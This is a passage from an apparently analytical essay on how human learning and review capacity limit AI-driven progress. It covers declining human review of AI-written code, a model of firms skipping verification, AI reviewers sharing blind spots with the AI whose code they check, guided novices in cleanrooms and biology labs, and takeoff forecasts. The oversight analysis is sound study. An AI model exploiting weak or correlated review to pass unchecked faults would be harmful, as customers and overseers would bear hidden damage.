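Authors also seem to understand less of what they submit. Forty-nine percent of respondents said it was now more common for authors to be unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said it was less common. This fits the Trio experiment described earlier, in which programmers with an AI assistant learned less about the code they had produced. A change that its author doesn't understand can reach customers if the reviewer approves it at a glance.

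But reviewers may also be choosing more carefully what to learn. In the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as a program's design and purpose, partly because AI tools catch many smaller faults. A reviewer who understands why a change exists and how it fits the rest of the program may be able to leave the individual lines to a machine. However, interviewees warned that some AI-written changes pass every test and still do damage that only someone who knows the product would foresee. One such change fixed a fault but broke the way most people viewed their email, and the team noticed only after merging it.

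Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. In the later period, people reviewed about 80% of the merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappears if projects are weighted by their number of contributors instead of their number of pull requests.

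Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but less than 30% by spring 2026. The decline was smaller in projects that were active throughout this period. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone, so some may use ordinary automation with little AI.

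By June 2026, AI-written code received 36% as many review comments per thousand lines as code had in early 2024, and other code received 46% as many. The median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as before. If these figures applied to the same code, reviewers would have written 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments per contributor as before. The figures cover different sets of code, so this estimate is rough, but it resembles the pattern at He and colleagues' company, where the number of commented reviews per reviewer hardly changed. AI-written code may also be wordier, in which case comments per line could fall even if each change got as much attention as before.

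Open-source projects also leave more submissions unused. In early 2024 they merged 75% of pull requests within eight weeks. By the second quarter of 2026 that share had fallen to 57%, while the number submitted had almost quadrupled. About 124,000 pull requests from that quarter remained unmerged after eight weeks, up from 18,000 in early 2024. The later sample includes more repositories, and many of the unmerged changes may have been poor. But because maintainers can turn work away, they don't have to either study all of it or accept it unread.

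*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human oversight may be recovering. In its sample of open-source projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the 14% typical of human-written ones by early 2026. However, for 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, independent review looks more common for agents' work than for people's; otherwise, it looks less common. The open-source evidence therefore doesn't settle whether people are checking less, but it shows that skipping review is not inevitable.

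### More code than new software

AI coding tools have increased the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Tools that autocomplete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones. Releases, the versions that developers publish for people to use, rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise.

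Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This corresponds to an r of −3 in the production function introduced earlier, well below the range of −1 to 0 in the table there. With a weight of 0.43 on human effort, the function reproduces a 30% rise in releases from a 180% rise in commits. Unlimited AI effort would then raise releases by only 33%, so nearly all the possible gain would already have occurred.

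That would be a very low ceiling, but the estimate covers developers who had only recently begun to use these tools, and firms that reorganise their work might do much better. The estimate is also not a measure of learning, because the human effort it counts includes deciding what to build, coordinating with colleagues and supporting customers. It also counts releases regardless of how many improvements each one contains.

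The flat usage figures suggest a limit that faster reviewers could not remove, since people have only so many hours to spend on apps and a new app may take users from an old one. He et al. had no release records, so the company they studied may have merged twice as many changes per developer without giving its customers twice as much of what they wanted.

### Why a firm would use work it has not checked

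Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a model of why firms would bypass human checking. In its simplest form, each task has two costs:

Cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing capacity

Cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

Computing capacity here includes the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. The feedback delay is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good, which might be milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running and years for an investment in a new company. A long delay makes verification expensive even if the checking is quick, because the person who approved the work remains responsible until the result is known. The cost to automate falls as computing capacity grows, but the cost to verify falls only if people become more experienced, feedback arrives sooner or experts' wages fall.

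Suppose a firm has 100 tasks, numbered from easiest to hardest, and a worker can do any of them for $100. AI can do task 1 for $2.50, task 2 for $5 and so on, so it costs no more than a worker on tasks 1 to 40. Checking AI's work costs $2 for task 1, $4 for task 2 and so on, and the firm will spend up to $100 to check a task, which is enough for any of tasks 1 to 50. At this stage, the firm can afford to check everything AI does.

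In the next two rows of the table, the cost of AI halves and then halves again. In the last row, experience falls by a fifth, which makes checking more expensive. The final column assumes that one in ten unchecked results is not what the firm intended.

| AI cost of task *n* | Checking cost of task *n* | Tasks AI does | Checked | Unchecked | Unchecked and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 × *n* | $2.00 × *n* | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
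| $1.25 × *n* | $2.00 × *n* | 80 | 50 | 30 | 3 |
| $0.63 × *n* | $2.00 × *n* | 100 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| $0.63 × *n* | $2.50 × *n* | 100 | 40 | 60 | 6 |

The number of bad results rises even though the AI is equally reliable in every row. The firm could have people do tasks 51 to 100, but AI is cheaper, and much of the damage from a bad result may fall on customers or the public. Catalini and colleagues call this damage a "Trojan Horse" externality and expect it to build up unnoticed.

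The fall in experience in the last row also comes from the model, in which people gain experience by doing routine work or practising on simulations, and lose it over time. If AI takes over routine work and total practice time falls by a fifth, experience eventually falls by a fifth as well. Firms would then be less able to check AI's work just as they came to depend on it more.

The company He and colleagues describe kept merging code after its reviewers could no longer keep up, which fits the model's main prediction. But the model doesn't support its creators' claim that people's capacity to verify strictly caps the value of AI's work. In their production equation, verified AI work is a share of all AI work, so if the share holds steady, doubling the AI work doubles the verified work. The equation limits which kinds of task people can feasibly check, but not how much of each kind they can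 check, so the limit is more like a slowdown on some tasks than a cap. The company's reviewers did seem to have a limit on how much they could check, because their time was limited.

The model also assumes that unverified AI work adds nothing to output. That is too strict for software, where plenty of code works even if no person has read it. Automated tests can check some of this code, but the model treats any check a machine can do as ordinary AI work. Human verification is therefore scarce partly by definition, because it covers only what machines cannot yet check.

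Catalini and colleagues expect firms to fill the gap by having AI check AI, and warn that this can create false confidence. Suppose an AI system introduces a serious fault in 10% of its changes and an AI reviewer misses 10% of faults. If the misses are unrelated to how the faults arose, 1% of changes reach users with a serious fault. If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the system that wrote the code and misses every fault, 10% do, even though every change passed review. AI review covers 84% of pull requests at He and colleagues' company, so the quality of its code depends heavily on which case is closer to the truth.

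### What stable revert rates can show

If the company was building up hidden damage, some of it might appear as reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. But reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4 while pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8, so reverts became a slightly smaller share of the total. In the week or two after an AI-written change, its author was more likely than usual to submit a bug fix, and more likely by about the same amount to submit a new feature. The developers seem to have been busier in general, rather than with repairs in particular.

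This is fairly good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If a large share of the unreviewed changes had contained obvious faults, the company would probably have had to undo many more of them. The result also weakens the case for requiring a person to read every routine change.

It is much weaker evidence about the risk in Catalini and colleagues' model, which is greatest where feedback is slow. Suppose some changes contain security holes or design flaws that take three years on average to discover, at a steady rate. Four months after a merge, only about one in ten of these flaws would have been found. Engineers would also be more likely to fix an old flaw with a new change than to undo the original, so many of these flaws would never show up as reverts. The company's heaviest use of AI came in the last few months of the study, so slow problems had little time to appear.

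Bug fixes per developer, however, grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole, which does fit the prediction of hidden damage. Developers may have used AI to clear old faults they had never had time to fix, or they may have been repairing new faults in AI-written code. He and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no access to the company's list of known faults. A 2014 study cited by Bodkin and colleagues also gives some reason to expect delayed harm. It found that participation in code review helps predict how many defects appear after release.

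Revert rates also don't measure what people know about their own software. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees was reluctant to automate reviewing because it was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". A team that has stopped reading its code may notice no difference until something breaks that its AI tools cannot repair. For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues propose audits of developers' understanding, a policy discussed in a later section.

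Better evidence would be slow to collect. A company could choose at random which low-risk changes people review, then compare faults and repair times over several years. It could also plant known faults in test copies of its code and record which ones human reviewers and AI reviewers find, to see whether they miss the same ones.

For now, software shows that firms can bypass a human bottleneck within months when they are free to change their own rules, partly because they can undo many software changes quickly and cheaply. A pacemaker manufacturer could not recall a faulty implant so easily. Practice differs widely even among software organisations. Newman and colleagues report that the software firm StrongDM tells its AI agents that people must not review code, while guidelines from the Debian operating-system project require human review of every pull request.

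## How fast people can carry out physical work directed by AI

A software company can release a change that nobody has read, because computers do everything that follows. But people will do much of the work of making a new pump, drug or battery by hand until robots can do all of it. They may not need to understand the design. Most people can assemble a bookcase by following instructions without knowing why it needs a back panel, and an AI system watching them could point out a missing screw before they put the shelves in.

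How well people carry out physical work directed by AI seems to depend heavily on the kind of guidance. In one cleanroom, novices whose headsets tracked every step worked about as well as experienced users. In a much larger trial, novices who could ask AI chatbots for help were no more likely to complete a set of laboratory tasks than novices who could only search the web.

### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

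In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how much AI direction could add to physical output. They expect AI to take over most thinking before robots can take over most physical work, so in the meantime people would work under AI direction. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so an AI system could see what each person was doing and give advice in real time. The system could also use the recordings to improve whole factories, and adjust the plan for a large project as people finished their parts.

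Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Estimated increase | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | Studies of how much output varies between workers |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | Studies of how much productivity varies between firms |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | Their own judgement |

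The three factors multiply to 12, which the research note rounds to 10. The note describes itself as rough and says the size of each gain is uncertain.

For the first factor, Davidson and Hadshar cite a study of mostly manual jobs in which the standard deviation of output was about 20% of the average. If output follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above the average, about one in 740, produces 1.6 times as much as the average worker. A similar study gives a figure of 1.9 times. To double output per worker, AI would therefore have to make the average person slightly better than the best of 740. Davidson and Hadshar think AI might make people more productive than today's best workers, but they have no direct evidence that it can.

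The figure for organisations comes from three papers, which suggest that a firm two standard deviations above the average is between 1.7 and 3.7 times as productive. Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations here instead of three because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but not its machinery. This gain requires relatively little learning from workers, for example when an AI system orders parts earlier or moves two machines closer together. But it may overlap with the first gain. If the best firms do well partly because they employ the best workers, multiplying the two factors counts those workers' effect twice.

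The third factor depends on office workers moving into manual jobs once AI can do their mental work. That would require the most learning, since the newcomers would all be novices. If 60% of a country's workers already do manual jobs, the manual workforce can grow by at most two-thirds, even if everyone else switches. Some people would probably prefer to retire or live on state support, and those who did switch would need tools and somewhere to work.

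The total gain ranges from about 2.7 times, with the lowest figures for workers and firms and no extra manual workers, to about 14 times, with the highest figures and twice as many manual workers. On this evidence, a tenfold gain is possible but towards the optimistic end of the range.

David Manheim, a risk researcher, objected that the estimate could be much too low. He argued that assuming a normal distribution predetermines the conclusion. If productivity has a fat tail, meaning that a few workers are many times better than the rest, bringing everyone up to their level would do far more than double output. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, replied that the studies he had seen usually found a normal distribution, even when they measured output objectively, and that the clear exceptions were mostly in elite knowledge work. He agreed that the studies might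 miss some differences between workers, such as their effect on a team's morale.

Todd's reply seems right for most manual jobs, because nobody can lay bricks 20 times as fast as an average bricklayer. But Forethought also cites a study in which a worker two standard deviations above the norm was 7 times as productive as the median worker, and one three standard deviations above was 25 times as productive. Using 7 instead of 2 for the first factor would raise the total from 12 to 42.

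However, the size of the gap between workers matters only if AI can teach average workers what the best ones do differently. If an excellent welder is better because she knows which joint to weld first, an AI system can tell everyone else in one sentence, but instruction won't close a gap that comes from her steadier hand.

### How long the gain would take

AI direction can raise output tenfold only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. The growth rate during the change depends on how long it takes. If it took two years, output would more than triple each year. Over ten years, output would grow about 26% a year, and over thirty years about 8%. Even 8% is fast by historical standards, but society would have much longer to adapt.

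Forethought gives no figure for how fast people can carry out physical work directed by AI. Davidson and Hadshar expect that firms could in principle introduce AI direction quite quickly, because it needs no new robots, but that in practice the pace will depend on "human adaptability, regulation and other human factors". In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also treat AI-directed labour as the first phase of industrial growth. The time people need to learn to work this way therefore has to be estimated from experiments with guided workers.

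### Novices with a headset

*Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes APEX, a system that guides people through making tiny devices in a cleanroom. New users normally need months or years of mentoring to learn this work. With APEX, an expert first performs a procedure while wearing a headset, and the system matches the recording to the written steps. When a novice wears the headset, APEX identifies the current step from the video, displays the next action and warns of mistakes. In one case, a user set a machine to 100 watts for 10 seconds instead of 50 watts for 30 seconds, and APEX warned them before the error could ruin the device. The system recognised and corrected four kinds of mistake with an average accuracy of 96%.

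The researchers compared experts, novices with APEX and novices with only an operating manual. In an etching task, the novices with manuals often did steps in the wrong order or failed to finish, while those with APEX were as productive as a typical experienced user. When coating a surface with a thin film, the novices with APEX got the thickness within the target range on their first attempt, while those with manuals produced broken films or missed the target by a wide margin. The results were similar when the task was printing a fine pattern on silicon.

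The APEX experiment shows that a guided novice can do a known procedure well very soon after starting, which is what matters for implementation. Lin and colleagues conclude that APEX can cut the time needed to acquire the skill from months or years to hours, but this overstates the results because the novices wore the headset throughout. A researcher with two years of mentoring can do the work without a headset and probably knows what to try when a machine behaves strangely. Five of the study's 13 researchers also work for UltraReality Technology, so an independent replication would be valuable.

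Guidance seems to help mainly with the first few repetitions of a task. *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) tested augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what a person sees. Participants assembled surgical instruments in a simulated operation, once with the usual paper manual and once with the overlay. They were significantly faster with the overlay, but the advantage was limited to people who had used the instruments only a few times in real operations, with the cutoff between four and six uses.

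For a hospital that uses the same instruments every day, guidance would save little time after the first week or so. It would save much more if AI systems kept changing the instruments, because even experienced staff would be beginners with each new set.

A guide can also direct only what it can see. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, summarises a study of 35 emergency crew members and 11 doctors. The crews treated simulated patients while a doctor watched through their glasses and gave advice. The glasses led to fewer communication breakdowns than radio, but calls lasted longer than by phone. Shared visual attention between doctor and crew averaged about 56%, and missed views made it harder for them to coordinate. The crew also overheard less of what their own teammates said. An AI system might answer faster than a doctor, but it would see no more of the scene through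 the same glasses.

### Novices with a chatbot

The best evidence on AI and hands-on work comes from a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology. Active Site ran the trial to find out whether AI gives untrained people dangerous laboratory skills, but the trial also tests how well people can follow an AI system's advice at the bench.

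The trial involved 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025 they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. The researchers randomly assigned half to use only the web and half to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The only teaching participants received was safety training and an introduction to AI models. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

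Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor any difference in success on an individual task was statistically significant. The largest difference on an individual task was in growing human cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, a statistically significant difference.

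Since so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may also have made success less likely. The AI group showed some signs of getting further within the tasks, with a larger share getting through at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

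The trial is weak evidence that AI doesn't help at all. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the web group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Because the actual rates were so much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, because far more than four people would have finished if chatbots had turned novices into competent technicians within eight weeks.

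The models' lack of knowledge probably wasn't the main problem. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI beat those without it on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. So the models had a lot of knowledge that could have helped the people in the laboratory, but much of it went unused there.

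In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, so the models had no images showing what had gone wrong. The models also made technical errors that a novice would find hard to spot. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to believe that the models were helping less, while the web group became more confident that AI would have helped them.

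In the cleanroom, by contrast, novices did not have to know what to ask, because APEX monitored them continuously, drew on recordings of experts using the same machines and interrupted when they made a mistake. That could explain much of the difference in results. But the cleanroom tasks were also much shorter, and the novices there had a written procedure, so the studies do not show how much a headset would have helped in the biology trial.

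The trial's results are also weak evidence about newer models. In a post published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the trial's leaders calls it a snapshot of mid-2025 and points out that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. A newer model might make fewer technical errors and notice more in a photograph, which would remove two of the obstacles, but it might still do little for a person whose hands shake. A new trial could use the web group's results as a baseline for what novices can do without AI. But this trial took a team of four more than a year, so the evidence is likely to stay well behind the models.

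Companies have so far found little use for AI in laboratory work. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents and only 1% in laboratory experiments.

### What guided workers remember

Workers who follow instructions may finish sooner and learn less. *ExplorAR* (2025) compared three ways of teaching older adults to use smartphone apps: an augmented reality display that showed them where to tap at each step, guidance while they experimented, and a video. People who followed the step-by-step display spent the least time learning, about 81 seconds on average, compared with 109 for guided experimentation and 113 for video. But when they later did the tasks on their own, they were the slowest and made the most mistakes. Those who had experimented were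 the fastest and made the fewest mistakes.

In *From Following to Understanding* (Zhang, Yan and Suzuki, 2025), sixteen people wore a headset that displayed written instructions for making coffee and for wiring a simple circuit. In one of the two tasks, the headset also displayed short questions about why a step mattered or what would happen if they did it differently. Quiz scores were 0.66 standard deviations higher with the questions. People also completed more of the tasks successfully, 95% compared with 69%, although a difference that large could easily be chance with so few participants.

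Thirteen of the 16 participants said they followed clear instructions automatically when no questions prompted them to think. One zeroed a scale as instructed without realising it was there to weigh the water. Several said they trusted the instructions completely, and two had no doubts until the task failed. How well people thought they understood a task was unrelated to their quiz scores, so a firm could not tell how well its workers understood a task just by asking them.

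Whether a firm benefits from training workers instead of just guiding them depends on how many times they repeat the job. Suppose a guided worker needs 60 minutes to assemble a device, and a trained worker needs 45 minutes after 30 hours of training. Training saves 15 minutes per device, so it takes 120 devices to make up for the 30 hours. If AI systems replace the design after every 100 devices, the firm is better off with guided workers who never learn any of the designs.

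Faster design could therefore reduce how much people learn about each product without slowing production. If the guidance was wrong, though, an experienced worker might notice that a part did not fit the way such parts usually do, while someone who had only ever followed instructions would probably carry on. This might not matter much for a coffee machine, but a regulator would have good reason to insist on the 30 hours for an aircraft engine.

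### Experience curves and the Liberty ships

Workers and factories become more productive as they repeat a job, even without new training. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published a rule for how quickly this happens, now known as an experience curve. Each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labour needed for one aircraft fell by about 20%. As a formula:

Hours for unit *n* = hours for the first unit × *n*^(−0.32)

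If the first aircraft takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512. The hundredth takes about 227 hours and the thousandth about 108. The hours fall quickly at first because doubling total output from one aircraft takes only one more, while doubling it from 500 takes 500 more.

The rate at which costs fall as production grows varies widely between industries. In figures that Forethought collected to estimate how quickly robots might become cheaper, costs halve after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware and after 2 to 10 in energy. Under Wright's rule, the labour needed per unit halves after about three doublings. These figures describe costs, which also fall for reasons unrelated to how fast people learn.

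Progress along an experience curve depends on how many units have been built, so faster production can speed it up. A factory that builds ten aircraft a month takes 100 months to build a thousand. Ten such factories take ten months, and they learn as much as the single factory would if each immediately adopts what the others discover. Factories rarely share lessons that well, but an AI system directing the work in all of them could pass on an improvement the same day. The factories could then move down the curve ten times as fast as one factory alone, without any individual worker learning faster.

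Frequent design changes have the opposite effect. Under Wright's rule, building 1,000 aircraft of one design takes about 159,000 hours if the first takes 1,000 hours. Building 100 aircraft of each of ten designs takes about 327,000 hours, roughly twice as much labour, if nothing learned on one design helps with the next. In practice, some of it would help, particularly if the designs shared parts. But even a firm that could obtain a better design every month might do better to keep building an older one, unless the improvement was worth the extra labour.

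The Liberty ships are a well-known example of rapid learning in wartime. American shipyards built about 2,700 of these standard cargo ships during the Second World War, and many of the workers had never worked in a shipyard before. The first ship took about eight months to build, but later in the war yards typically finished one in less than two months.

Economists long treated the improvement at the Liberty shipyards as a clear case of learning by doing. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Peter Thompson found in archival records that the yards had kept adding equipment throughout the programme. He concluded that this investment explained much of the improvement that earlier studies had attributed to learning. Some of the gain also came from lowering quality.

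Separating the effect of investment from that of learning can greatly change estimates of how fast people learn. Suppose labour per ship falls by 20% with each doubling of output, and investment accounts for half of the exponent in the learning-curve formula. Learning alone would then reduce labour by only about 11% per doubling, and halving it would take about six doublings instead of three. After 100 ships, hours per ship would be down 52% rather than 77%.

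Thompson's finding, however, gives some reason to think that human learning need not hold back production much. The yards still built the ships quickly with inexperienced workers, partly because better equipment reduced how much the workers had to learn. A country that wanted to build AI-generated designs quickly could use the same approach, although someone would first have to make the equipment.

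### Skills that instructions leave out

Equipment and instructions cannot replace all of a skilled worker's knowledge, because much of it is hard to put into words. An experienced laboratory technician can tell at a glance that cells are unhealthy, and a machinist can hear that a drill is about to break.

A camera can capture some tacit knowledge that is hard to write down. Lin and colleagues recorded where experts looked and how they moved their hands, and novices could use this information without anyone having to describe it. This may also explain YouTube's popularity in the biology trial, because a video shows how to hold and move things in a way that a chatbot's text does not. More than half of the web group managed to grow cells within eight weeks without a mentor. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult for novices, since people traditionally learn sterile technique and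 how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. Some skills that seem to require an apprenticeship may therefore need only a good demonstration and time to practise.

Other skills require physical control that people cannot learn from a demonstration alone. The first task in the trial was to measure small amounts of coloured liquid accurately. So few people met the standard at first that on the second day the researchers introduced an easier standard for moving on to other tasks. The steps are simple to explain, but people need repetition to control their hands. An AI system could shorten this practice by pointing out each error at once, or it could give the job to a machine. R&D World describes one company building a laboratory where robots measure out liquids around the clock while biologists concentrate on designing experiments.

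The hardest case is a design that nobody has ever built. APEX could guide novices through etching because experts had already done it many times. For a new device, there is no expert whose work can be recorded, so the AI system has to predict what will go wrong.

Lin and colleagues tried this with a brain implant made from a rubber so soft that normal manufacturing methods damage it. APEX proposed a new procedure in which people would make the top layer separately and then transfer it onto the device. The layer was too difficult to transfer, so APEX suggested using a different material to carry it across, and this worked. In another test, APEX found suitable settings for a coating after two measurements, while researchers without it had needed 12.

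The first people to build an AI-generated design will probably fail many times, and they will need enough skill to tell a bad procedure from a badly performed one. If a novice's film tears, for example, it may be unclear whether the AI system should change the recipe or ask the novice to try again more gently. Once one skilled team has succeeded, cameras can record what they did and other workers can copy it within days. The number of people who can do that first build may therefore limit how many new physical designs come into use, even if plenty of workers can make copies.

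## How human learning rates enter estimates of takeoff speed

None of the best-known estimates of takeoff speed includes a number for how fast people learn. Forecasters usually leave learning speed out or include it only implicitly in another assumption, such as how easily workers can change jobs. The omission could matter a great deal if people have to learn each generation of a technology before anyone can start on the next, but much less otherwise.

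### What a shorter learning time would do

Suppose each generation of a battery stores 1.5 times as much energy as the one before and, as in the earlier example of successive pumps, engineers have to learn each generation before an AI system can design the next. If learning takes twelve months, batteries improve 1.5 times a year. If it takes three months, four generations fit into a year, and the improvement is 1.5⁴, or about 5.1 times. If it takes one month, the improvement is 1.5¹², or about 130 times. In general:

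Improvement per year = (gain per generation)^(12 / months of learning)

Halving the learning time squares the yearly improvement. Doubling learning speed, as the best tutoring trial did, would therefore raise a yearly improvement of 1.5 times to 2.25 times, and one of 5.1 times to about 26 times. But cutting the time from twelve months to one would require people to learn twelve times as fast, and no study described earlier found anything close to that. Engineers would be more likely to reach one month by learning a twelfth as much about each battery.

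The calculation assumes that the AI system designs each battery instantly, that building and testing take no time, and that work on the next battery can't start until engineers have finished studying the last. If building and testing added two months to each generation, one month of learning would give a 5.1-fold increase per year instead of a 130-fold increase.

It also assumes that every generation brings the same gain. The table shows the yearly improvement when the gains are smaller. In the last row, the gain starts at 50% and halves with each generation as the technology matures.

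| Gain per generation | 12 months of learning | 3 months | 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 | 5.1 | 130 |
| 1.2 times | 1.2 | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| 1.1 times | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 1.05 times | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 times at first, then half as much extra each time | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

With shrinking gains, the battery never gets more than about 2.4 times as good as the original, however fast people learn. Small gains are less of a problem if they are also quick to learn. A 10% improvement gives faster progress than a 50% improvement if it takes less than a quarter as long to learn.

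### Forecasts built on computing power

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model forecasts AI progress mainly from effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system, scaled up to reflect better algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. If AI could do all of them by 2100, he thought there was about a 50% chance that going from 20% to 100% would take less than three years. He warned that his probabilities were not robust, and they are now more than three years old, but later models still use parts of his framework.

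The model has no parameter for human learning, but slow learning affects Davidson's reasoning in two opposite ways. New researchers may need years before they can contribute to advanced chip design, so extra money might not speed up progress right away. But slow adaptation could also shorten the takeoff. An AI system that can do a fifth of an accountant's tasks is of little use until her firm reorganises the work around it. Firms have typically needed decades to do this with earlier technologies, and they won't have time if AI goes from partly to fully capable within a few years. The first systems they can readily use will be ones that need little reorganisation, and those may be almost capable enough to do the whole job.

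Davidson expected actual use to take much longer. If AI did what people intended, he thought it would take about ten years to go from being deployed in 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. He based this on his judgement of the usual delays in adopting technology, opposition from workers, and caution about handing over decisions. Learning is presumably part of the usual delays, but the estimate doesn't show how large a part.

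In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model in which more research effort speeds up technology, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. They calculate that research effort must grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of progress in that time. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, or about 10 million-fold over a decade. That would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress, before they allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

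MacAskill and Moorhouse say that human learning is hard to speed up. They compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. But they use this point to support their worry about rushed decisions, and their equation does not include learning.

The data behind the equation may already reflect human learning speed. The model measures technology by productivity, which rises only when people put new technology to use, so the historical figures include the time people took to learn it. But those figures come from a period when the number of researchers grew by about 4% a year, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if research effort grew by 400% a year and people learned no faster.

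Two footnotes in the paper show how much this could matter. One allows for fixed lags of a few years between research and its effects, which would delay the century of progress without cancelling it. The other considers what happens if more and more of the remaining research has to wait for experiments that researchers can only do one after another. With 10 million times the research effort, productivity would then grow by about 20% a year, above the roughly 15% needed for a tenfold acceleration. But according to the footnote, the case is no longer clear once ideas also become harder to find. If people had to understand each result before choosing the next experiment, their learning would slow research in the same way.

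Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) takes the gap in effective compute from Davidson and connects it to a model of the whole economy. It comes closer to including human learning, because users can choose what happens to workers when AI takes over their tasks. By default, workers move instantly to tasks that AI cannot yet do. In the alternative, each worker can do only one task and never learns another.

Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over 100 tasks, and AI takes over 90 of them. By default, the displaced workers can learn the remaining jobs and move to them, so each remaining task has ten workers. In the alternative, they can't, so each still has one. Suppose also that AI can do unlimited amounts of the 90 tasks, and that r, which measures how easily one input replaces another, is −1. The economy's total labour input then rises 100-fold by default but only tenfold in the alternative.

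More realistically, the economy would start near the lower figure and approach the higher one as people retrained. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model omits retraining periods, job searches and the difficulty of moving house, and cites research that typically finds substantial obstacles of this kind after large economic shocks. It calls the default a relatively aggressive estimate of how fast AI could affect the economy.

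Takeoff in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is faster than in Davidson's central estimate. As Reed notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), AI systems in the scenario become "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task" within a year of the full automation of coding. The forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need for each advance, then divided by how much AI would speed up the research. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete at 4 to 4.5 months. This measure is also based on human speed, since a task's length is the number of hours a skilled person would need to do it, but it does not include the time anyone would need to learn from the result.

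### When adoption sets the pace

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. One of their examples is the electrification of factories, which took about 40 years. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole factory around electricity, which also meant organising, hiring and training workers differently.

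The essay gives reasons to expect delay but no learning rate, so a reader cannot work out how much sooner the effects would arrive if training took half as long. The comparison with electricity may also mislead for very capable AI. Factory workers had to learn to use electric machines, but an AI system that could do a whole job would already have most of the necessary knowledge. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects the spread of such systems to look more like the arrival of skilled workers than the spread of cars.

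Even skilled workers need colleagues who know what to ask them for, and in some industries a regulator has to approve their work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seems strongest for AI that people use as a tool and for fields where mistakes are dangerous. It is weaker for a software firm that can hand a whole project to AI, and weakest where AI systems do the work for one another.

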